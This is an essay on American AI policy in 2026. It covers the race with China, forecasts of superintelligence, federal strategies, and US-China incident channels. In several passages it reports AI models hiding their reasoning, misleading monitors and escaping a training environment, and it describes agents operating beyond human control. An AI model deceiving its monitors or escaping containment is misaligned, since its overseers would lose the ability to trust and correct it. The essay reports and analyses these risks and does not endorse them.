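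The rest of the list suggests that the task force has a broader purpose than racing for a decisive weapon, although having an intelligence director in charge might suggest such a race. Consumer protection and federal hiring matter if AI is about to change much of American life, but they would matter much less to a group whose main purpose was to get superintelligence before China. The members could still discuss superintelligence, and the intelligence director is well placed to find out whether China is trying to build it.

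Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high". He could believe this without expecting superintelligence, although it sounds like the superintelligence premise. The first country to build a model like Mythos can find flaws in its rivals' software before the rivals fix them. The second country would recover, but it could first suffer months of stolen secrets and damaged networks, which an intelligence director would reasonably call a high risk.

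To justify hurrying, the argument needs more than a high risk. Being second must do serious harm, hurrying must make it less likely, and the benefit must exceed any new danger that hurrying creates. Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose that hurrying cuts the chance of China being first from 40% to 20%, and that a catastrophic AI accident would do 100 units of harm. If L is the harm from being second and q is the amount by which hurrying raises the chance of the accident, hurrying is worthwhile when:

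0.2 × L > 100 × q

| What the official believes | L | q | Harm avoided by hurrying | Harm added by hurrying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near and the leader stays ahead | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | Hurry |
| Superintelligence is near but rivals soon catch up | 5 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | Slow down |
| AI is an ordinary strategic technology | 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | Hurry |

With these numbers, Clayton's argument works for someone who accepts the whole superintelligence premise or rejects all of it. It fails for an official who expects superintelligence soon but thinks, like Dan Wang, that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind, because that official faces the dangers of very powerful AI and gets only a short lead in return.

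The result also depends on how China responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American sprint could start a Chinese one. If it did, and hurrying cut the chance of China being first by only four percentage points, the harm avoided in the top row would fall from 10 to 2. Hurrying would then only break even, even though the official in that row fully accepts the superintelligence premise.

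We therefore can't tell from Clayton's remark which kind of race he has in mind. The task force's report could make this clearer, particularly if it explains what the country must be first to do and how long the task force expects the advantage to last.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's statements about AI's dangers changed quickly that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he discussed AI's risks over lunch with the people who build it, and within another week he had a task force.

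The "hoax" remark does not show what he expected AI to become. People may dismiss talk of extinction because they think AI will never be powerful enough to cause it, or because they expect superintelligence and are confident that its makers will control it. The dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe depends on confidence in that control, so a president who wanted to race to superintelligence would also have reason to call the warnings a hoax.

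In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Someone who believed that a few months could determine who holds lasting power would probably set a stricter condition, because guardrails that left the country even slightly behind would be just as unacceptable. But this was a casual remark, so the word "far" is weak evidence of what Trump believes.

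On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He may have seen no conflict with his remarks earlier that month, since the September accord is a kind of guardrail that involves no regulation. His tone had changed more than his policy. In September he had mocked the most extreme fears about AI, and by November he accepted that it had dangers, but he still wanted the companies to do most of the controlling.

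## What AI developers forecast, and why official documents say less

In November 2026, while Trump was accepting guardrails and ruling out robust regulation, leaders of American AI companies were discussing how to limit superintelligence. Several of them have said they expect AGI or something beyond it no later than 2030. The main federal strategies and orders of 2025 and 2026 give no date for either.

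### What people at the companies expect

Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would "probably get developed" before Trump's presidency ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was certain that by 2030 an AI system would exceed the intelligence of all human beings combined. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported both predictions, which date from the winter of 2024–25. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

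People who work with unreleased models have become more worried since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

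Nobody in this account claimed to have superintelligence, and Mills wrote that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

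Six days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they wanted "deliberate choices" about superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

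They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might score 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

The proposal is far from a working agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to any that broke it. They also gave no date for superintelligence. They did want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is already a practical problem at OpenAI. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models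 in September after an agent escaped from a training environment.

Anthropic's study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026), the study surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

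A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than superintelligence, because it takes only one brilliant result in one field. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced such a result by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. More relevant to a race, Sacher and colleagues' survey also found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. Much of the staff's work is building AI, so many of them expect something close to the automated AI research that forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on.

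According to the PyTorchKR summary, Sacher and colleagues also put people's answers into an economic model. The median staff member's answers implied American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030. The median adult's implied 5.4%, which is still far above the growth of recent decades. The economy would double in less than four and a half years if the higher rate lasted, and in about 13 years at the lower rate.

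### What outside forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers the panel's forecasts for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

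The word "every" makes this milestone much harder to reach. Suppose that by some year AI has a 95% chance of reaching the standard in each of 20 occupations, and that success in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that it reaches the standard in all 20 is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. In reality, a better model would help in many occupations at once, so the chance would be higher, but a single difficult occupation could still delay the date by years. Assuming that AI reaches the milestone this century makes the forecast earlier, because it excludes the possibility that this happens later or never.

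The panel could so give a median of 2050 and still expect decisive AI sooner. A system that could do all of an AI laboratory's research but handled family law poorly would fail the test, yet it might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite an older survey, from 2023, that used a somewhat looser standard. The answers of its 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level.

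Some forecasters outside the companies expect AI to advance much faster. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) slightly shortened their already short forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They try to predict when AI will code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They prefer to start from the extra speed that AI gives these engineers, estimate how long it takes to double, and project it forward. For example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed would be 0.5. After four doublings it would be 8, so they would work nine times as fast. That would take two years if each doubling took six months, but four years if each took twelve, so a modest disagreement about the recent trend can change the forecast by years.

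Lifland and Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over research at a leading American company, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and the United States and China race for control of it. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it.

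| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
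| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

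He also reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after its publication. At the slower pace, that would take 36 to 46 months, which would put superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. This extrapolation is fragile because most of the scenario's acceleration comes in months that have not happened yet.

The last row of the table matters most for policy. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities correctly predicted that its economic effects would still be small. Sceptics of rapid change explain this difference by arguing, in Rendall and colleagues' summary, that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production and become part of everyday practice, which limits how fast an economy can speed up. If the sceptics are right, the pace of AI's effects will depend heavily on institutions,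 however quickly the models improve.

Leaving dates out of official documents is therefore not clearly a mistake. In mid-2026, the typical answer from the institute's panel, whose members have a good record in geopolitical forecasting, was more than 20 years away. Todd's results are a reason to expect AI sooner than the panel did, but he mainly scored short-term predictions about tests and revenue. A forecaster can underestimate progress on those and still be right about the last few occupations. Choosing 2027 or 2050 for a federal strategy would have meant siding with one group of serious forecasters against another.

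### Disbelief

Federal officials have not explained why their strategies leave out AGI, so the reasons must be inferred from their other statements and actions. The best-supported explanations are that Trump's AI advisers in 2025 did not believe the AI companies' forecasts, and that people within the government disagree. The least supported is that the whole administration shares those forecasts and is hiding it.

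Public statements and export policy suggest that officials do not believe the forecasts. In August 2025, David Sacks mocked the idea of a rapid take-off and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", though both could have stayed silent. A few months later the government allowed sales of H200 chips to China, which would be foolish if the forecasts were right.

But these statements came from two men in the same office, in the days after a disappointing product launch, and Krishnan had changed his tone by July 2026. Disbelief is a good explanation for why the Action Plan and the early chip decisions did not address superintelligence. It is a weaker explanation for the later documents, because by then officials had seen Mythos and knew that AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

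### Disagreement

Vice President JD Vance reacted differently from Sacks. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him about *AI 2027*. Vance said he had read it and that he worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

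That fear is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and Vance expressed it two months before the Action Plan appeared. But in the same interview he predicted that AI would mostly make workers more productive rather than replace them, as cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. Someone who fully accepted *AI 2027* would not make that prediction, because the AI in it soon does nearly everything better than people. Vance seems to have taken the scenario as a warning without adopting its dates. His remarks rule out the possibility that the plan is silent because nobody senior had heard of such forecasts.

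If officials disagreed about AGI, their joint documents would avoid the subject, while individual officials would discuss it more freely and say different things. This is roughly what happened. Vance worried in May about losing to China, and Sacks said in August that the doomers had been wrong. The Commerce Department approved chips for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military. Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but the Pentagon's AI strategy, released within weeks, did not mention AGI.

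The best proof of deliberate omission would be a draft of the Action Plan with a deleted passage on AGI, but no such draft has come to light. Some of the apparent disagreement among officials may also be about things other than when AGI will arrive, since Commerce and the Pentagon would argue about chip sales even if both expected it in 2050. Vance and Sacks were answering different questions, and an official could fear Chinese control of AI and still think that no company was about to pull far ahead of the others.

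### Concealment

If officials privately believed the forecasts, there would be some evidence of it, such as spending that their public reasons did not justify, or more open statements after they left office. No such spending is visible, and Genesis is far too small to be a hidden superintelligence project. But three former officials have described future AI as more impressive than the documents they worked on did.

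Ben Buchanan is the clearest case, because he forecast extraordinarily capable systems less than two months after leaving the White House. Weeks after leaving in 2026, Krishnan called the next 18 months to two years critical. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main staff drafter, later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that Ball had written an essay about "self-sovereign" AI agents, which could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control.

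Only Buchanan's remarks are good evidence of what an official believed while in office. Krishnan had said something quite different in 2025, when he had no obvious reason to pretend, and he may have changed his mind as the models improved. Ball wrote his essay more than a year after the Action Plan, while working for an AI developer.

Trump's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a policy of secrecy. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. An administration that was hiding a bid for lasting supremacy to avoid alarming China would probably not have let the president say this and then referred to a "race for Super Intelligence" on a government website. Individual officials may still be hiding what they expect.

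### Measures that make sense either way

Officials who are unsure when AGI will arrive can look for policies that would be useful whatever happens, and documents setting out such policies don't need to include a forecast. Jake Sullivan said in October 2024 that this was the Biden administration's approach. No Trump administration official has explained policy so clearly in these terms, but the Action Plan called for the Labor Department to prepare for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

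The companies have encouraged this approach. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two views. In one, AI spreads like the printing press or the internet, society has time to adapt, and conventional policy tools should work. The other concerns superintelligence. OpenAI wanted minimal extra regulation for AI with roughly today's abilities. A government could follow that advice for current models and leave superintelligence for later without deciding which view was right.

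Preparing for both possibilities would explain faster permits, a stronger grid and tests for hacking ability, but it explains other decisions poorly. A government preparing for both would set conditions in advance for changing course. The Action Plan sets none for open models, and the June 2026 order sets one only for cyber capabilities. Selling hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to China would also be a mistake in the very case that a cautious planner would want to guard against. The Pentagon's committee on AGI is the best sign of planning for a range of futures, but Congress had to require the Pentagon to create it.

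### Distrust of the companies' motives

AI companies profit when people expect superintelligence, because that expectation attracts investors and helps persuade governments to speed up permits or slow down rivals. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of AGI keep attracting money and attention because they are set too far in the future for anyone to check. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported a narrower suspicion about OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the paper a real improvement on earlier ones but pointed to a political committee, backed by OpenAI executives, that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

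Some officials share the distrust. Vance warned in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules, and in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". But both were attacking the companies' case for regulation, and neither said that the government had left AGI out of its strategies because the companies' dates were self-serving. If distrust does explain the omission, officials should take the same forecast more seriously when it comes from people with nothing to sell. Vance's response to *AI 2027* may be an example, since that forecast did not come from people selling AI models.

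Discounting the forecasts was reasonable in early 2025 but has become harder to defend. The companies have a stake in their forecasts, which is a reason to examine them but does not make them wrong. People can check forecasts for 2027 or 2030 when those years arrive, and Todd found that the companies' shorter-term forecasts were only a little too optimistic.

The companies have also begun to say things that could cost them money. According to Mills, Amodei repeated his call to pace frontier development when Anthropic was going public and investors were deciding what its shares were worth. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A sceptical official could answer that shared limits would also hold back OpenAI's rivals, and that Altman and Brockman have not yet named a limit that would stop OpenAI from doing anything.

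## What the gap implies for arguments about the race

Most federal policy since 2025 has pursued familiar aims in markets, chips and military strength, while leading AI companies have forecast superintelligence within years. People arguing about the race often attribute the companies' expectations to the government, or use those expectations to defend policies with much more ordinary aims.

### Does rivalry make a race unavoidable?

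According to one common argument, nobody can stop a race to superintelligence, because no great power can safely drop out. The argument has three steps.

1. The American and Chinese governments each believe that superintelligence is near and will give its first owner lasting power.
2. Neither can be sure that the other would keep a promise to hold back.
3. Both will therefore race, whatever the danger.

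The American record undermines the first step, because a government with that belief would hardly have approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to its rival. Rendall and colleagues also see the sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

A critic could answer that a race doesn't need governments. Five American companies are competing at the frontier, and federal policy helps them with faster permits and few rules. They might build superintelligence as soon and as carelessly as a state project would.

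That may be true, but it changes who could stop them. Regulation can sometimes prevent a race to the bottom, as Rendall and colleagues point out, but this is hard across national borders. Five companies under American law are much easier to restrain than two nuclear powers with no authority above them. In June 2026, for example, Howard Lutnick made Anthropic switch off its two best models with just a letter.

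The critic has a better point about why Washington holds back. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). So rivalry between states does help keep the companies racing, even if the president is thinking only of ordinary competition. But Washington chose this policy and could change it. Whether it is a good policy depends partly on what China would do with the extra time a slowdown would give it.

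### What China's government wants

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get industries to use AI, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a weak commitment. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean AI with many uses. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and JD Vance also compared it to the steam engine in Paris.

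Chinese officials' silence about AGI is no better as evidence than American officials' silence, since both could have reasons to keep quiet. The Chinese government's actions are more informative. Transformer reports no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Beijing also told its large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200. A government that expected the contest to end by 2028 would probably take every good chip it could get and worry about its own chip industry later, though it might still refuse them if it feared that they contained hidden controls.

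The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already racing for that advantage.

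The history of the race story gives him some support. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern shifted after 2021 and 2022 from anyone misusing AI to China getting AGI first and gaining "unspecified advantages".

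These accounts are less independent than they look. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their joint paper, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. A claim can also be useful to American companies and still be true.

The evidence against him comes mostly from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. These companies have had less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek became famous for achieving a lot with few resources, and Chinese models remain close behind American ones, so spending is an imperfect measure of ambition.

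Chinese officials have also begun to discuss very powerful AI. Two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export controls, partly because AI might escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence there with great interest but without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump now uses the word for all AI, so they could have been discussing any kind of AI.

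Officials who worry about AI escaping control evidently take powerful AI seriously, but they don't necessarily want to build it first, and the worry could make them more cautious. On the public evidence, China looks rather like the United States. Some of its companies are aiming for AGI, while its government mostly wants people to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about Beijing's policy up to 2026, but "almost entirely" is too strong given what Chinese executives have said about their own plans.

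### Would the United States be ready?

A government that does not plan for superintelligence may be unprepared if it arrives. Even a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 would justify some planning.

Governments may need to plan for superintelligence in advance, even if plans for a technology nobody has seen are likely to be wrong. They can improvise, as Lutnick did in June, but that episode took 18 days to settle, and an intelligence explosion might not allow so much time for corrections. Officials also can't improvise research on how to control AI, or staff who have spent years testing it.

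Some existing measures would still help, though their designers mostly had other problems in mind.

| Existing measure | How it would help with superintelligence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of frontier models | Officials would have experienced testers and early access | The threshold covers only hacking, and companies take part voluntarily |
| Export controls on AI models | Commerce could cut off foreign users within hours | A company's American staff could go on using the model |
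| Pentagon research on AI control | Its methods might restrain a system that works against its operators | The aim is reliable military AI, and success is uncertain |
| The Pentagon's committee on AGI | Senior officers would already have studied AGI and rivals' work on it | Its mandate ends in December 2027 |
| The White House accord with six companies | Monitoring could catch an AI agent that escapes | The government cannot enforce it |

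The biggest weakness is that the June order covers the release of models but not their use inside a company, where an intelligence explosion would most likely begin. A rule requiring companies to tell the government when AI takes over most of their research would help close this gap. It would impose little burden if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

### Room for agreement with China

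If the two governments are mainly competing for markets and influence, they should find it easier to reach agreements. Both can gain from trade and from fewer accidents, and either can later win back what it loses.

Cheating on an agreement is also less dangerous in ordinary competition. Suppose the two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, and either could cheat for six months before the other noticed. If they were competing over sales, the cheater would gain some customers and a somewhat better model. But six months might be enough to win a race for a decisive strategic advantage, so neither side would sign without very intrusive inspections.

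The best test so far is an American proposal for warnings about AI incidents, which Bessent presented to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent described it as a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News, he said that more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

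On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments said they had agreed to create the channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A day earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy had written in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts can be right, since agreeing to create a channel is much less than a treaty. In November, Bessent still described the channel as planned and said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

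A warning could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion to American servers would have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. An American official who called first could admit the accident, list the affected machines and explain how to shut the agent out. The Chinese side could check the list against its own records. This would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had planned an attack would be unlikely to help end it.

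The channel would be useless if the company did not notice the escape or did not tell its own government. Officials might also delay a warning, because admitting an accident reveals something about what the model can do. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see cybersecurity and crisis management as promising subjects for cooperation but mistrust as a serious obstacle.

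The channel alone probably does not show that ordinary competition made agreement possible, because enemies also cooperate when the stakes are enormous. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States even shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so fear of superintelligence can be a reason to cooperate. A government that expects superintelligence and is sure of controlling it would have the least interest in agreement.

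In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the talks depend on an American lead, and China might want better terms as it catches up. That would make agreements fragile but not impossible, since the weaker side also has reason to want warnings.

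Trade is clearer evidence that the two governments do not treat the contest as all or nothing. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", and described plans to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, but Trump and Xi still met that week. Bessent said they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI.

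The agreements so far are modest, and none limits how capable AI may become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation. Ordinary competition may have made it easier for him to talk to Xi, but it also gives him a commercial reason to refuse limits.

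### How quickly policy could change

American policy could turn into a real race if officials came to accept the superintelligence premise. They already have much of what they would need. The companies have built enormous data centres, the Commerce Department can block exports by letter, and the Pentagon has been told to plan for priority access to private computing power. Most officials don't seem to believe the premise, but beliefs about AI have changed quickly. The June order on frontier models came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

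Some officials already talk as though everything were at stake. In June, Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this is the claim about decisive advantage, without a date. Yet within two weeks he proposed the incident channel to China, and in November he was content for China to keep buying H200s under licence. Either he did not mean the remark literally or he thought the American lead was safe.

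A sudden turn in policy seems unlikely, mainly because officials have heard forecasts of superintelligence since at least 2025 without acting on them. Their record suggests that another forecast would not change policy, although a frightening demonstration might. A crash programme would also need money from Congress, but this is a weaker reason for doubt. Companies are already paying for the data centres, so a president could end chip sales, impose secrecy on the laboratories and tell them to hurry without asking Congress for much.

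Even then, believing that superintelligence is near could turn officials against racing. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar take superintelligence more seriously than almost anyone else in Congress, and they want to ban it. Policy would depend on whether officials thought they could control superintelligence and on what they thought China was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. Officials who wrongly assumed that a rival was certain to race could start a race themselves.

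Loose talk may already be having a small effect of this kind. Most of the Action Plan is about ordinary competition, but it opens by claiming that America is racing for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that this claim made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### The triple risk argument

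Rendall and colleagues argue that a real race could endanger the United States as well as everyone else. They begin with the simplest possibility, that America might lose. At most one country can win, and a race that America provoked would give China a reason to try much harder.

The next danger Rendall and colleagues describe is war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to count AI, so both sides might overestimate their own strength. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They consider such an attack less likely between nuclear powers, but think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

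The last danger is that people lose control of superintelligence, in which case no country wins. Building AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race would take time and money away from safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

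Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would reduce this danger, because the United States could use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and would then have to choose caution. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The September accord and the talks with China are signs of some concern, though neither obliges any company to slow down.

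The three dangers depend to different degrees on what governments believe.

| Danger | Does it require governments to believe superintelligence is near and decisive? |
|---|---|
| China wins | Partly. A Chinese company could get there first anyway, but a state-backed sprint would require the belief |
| Preventive war | Yes. No government would risk nuclear war to stop a slightly better commercial product |
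| War through automated or hasty decisions | No. Ordinary military competition could cause it |
| Loss of control | No. Competition between companies is enough, though a state race would make it worse |

The argument is therefore stronger as a warning against starting a race than as a description of 2026, since Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China is racing and see the United States as inconsistent. They also recognize that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control.

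Convincing the government that superintelligence is near could produce safety rules, but it could also produce the race that Rendall and colleagues fear. To avoid that race, they propose starting with steps that would not threaten China. They want the United States to fund safety research and publish the results, and to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Both steps would be worthwhile even if officials never agreed about when superintelligence will arrive.

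### Borrowed urgency

Some people who argue for winning the race change their premises partway through. They first claim that nothing else will matter if China wins, which makes sense if superintelligence is about to give one country lasting power. They then recommend measures that would increase American companies' sales, which is a benefit of ordinary competition.

The dispute over data centres is an example. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. It adds that Trump has aimed similar warnings largely at people who want to limit data centres or slow AI development. Pennsylvania limits data centres by requiring developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection. Those conditions would be hard to defend if a few months' delay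 could end the country's independence, but Pennsylvania can reasonably ask who will pay for the electricity if the delay would mean that some American companies lose part of a growing market.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the most important argument of this type. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and that this will make it more secure. He identifies three assumptions behind it:

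- a burst of speed produces a lasting lead
- regulation slows innovation a great deal
- the lead is worth more to national security than the oversight it replaces

Abiri argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads were short at the time, but not that they would stay short once AI took over AI research. At that pace, China would have caught up within another four months, but Sriram Krishnan still saw a small American lead in July 2026.

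Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. His case against the third assumption is stronger. Without oversight, he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. All but the last would harm national security even if superintelligence never arrived.

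A defender of deregulation could reply that combining the two readings is reasonable. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is near, so officials should consider both possibilities. Even a 10% chance of a decisive race could justify a measure whose everyday benefits are small.

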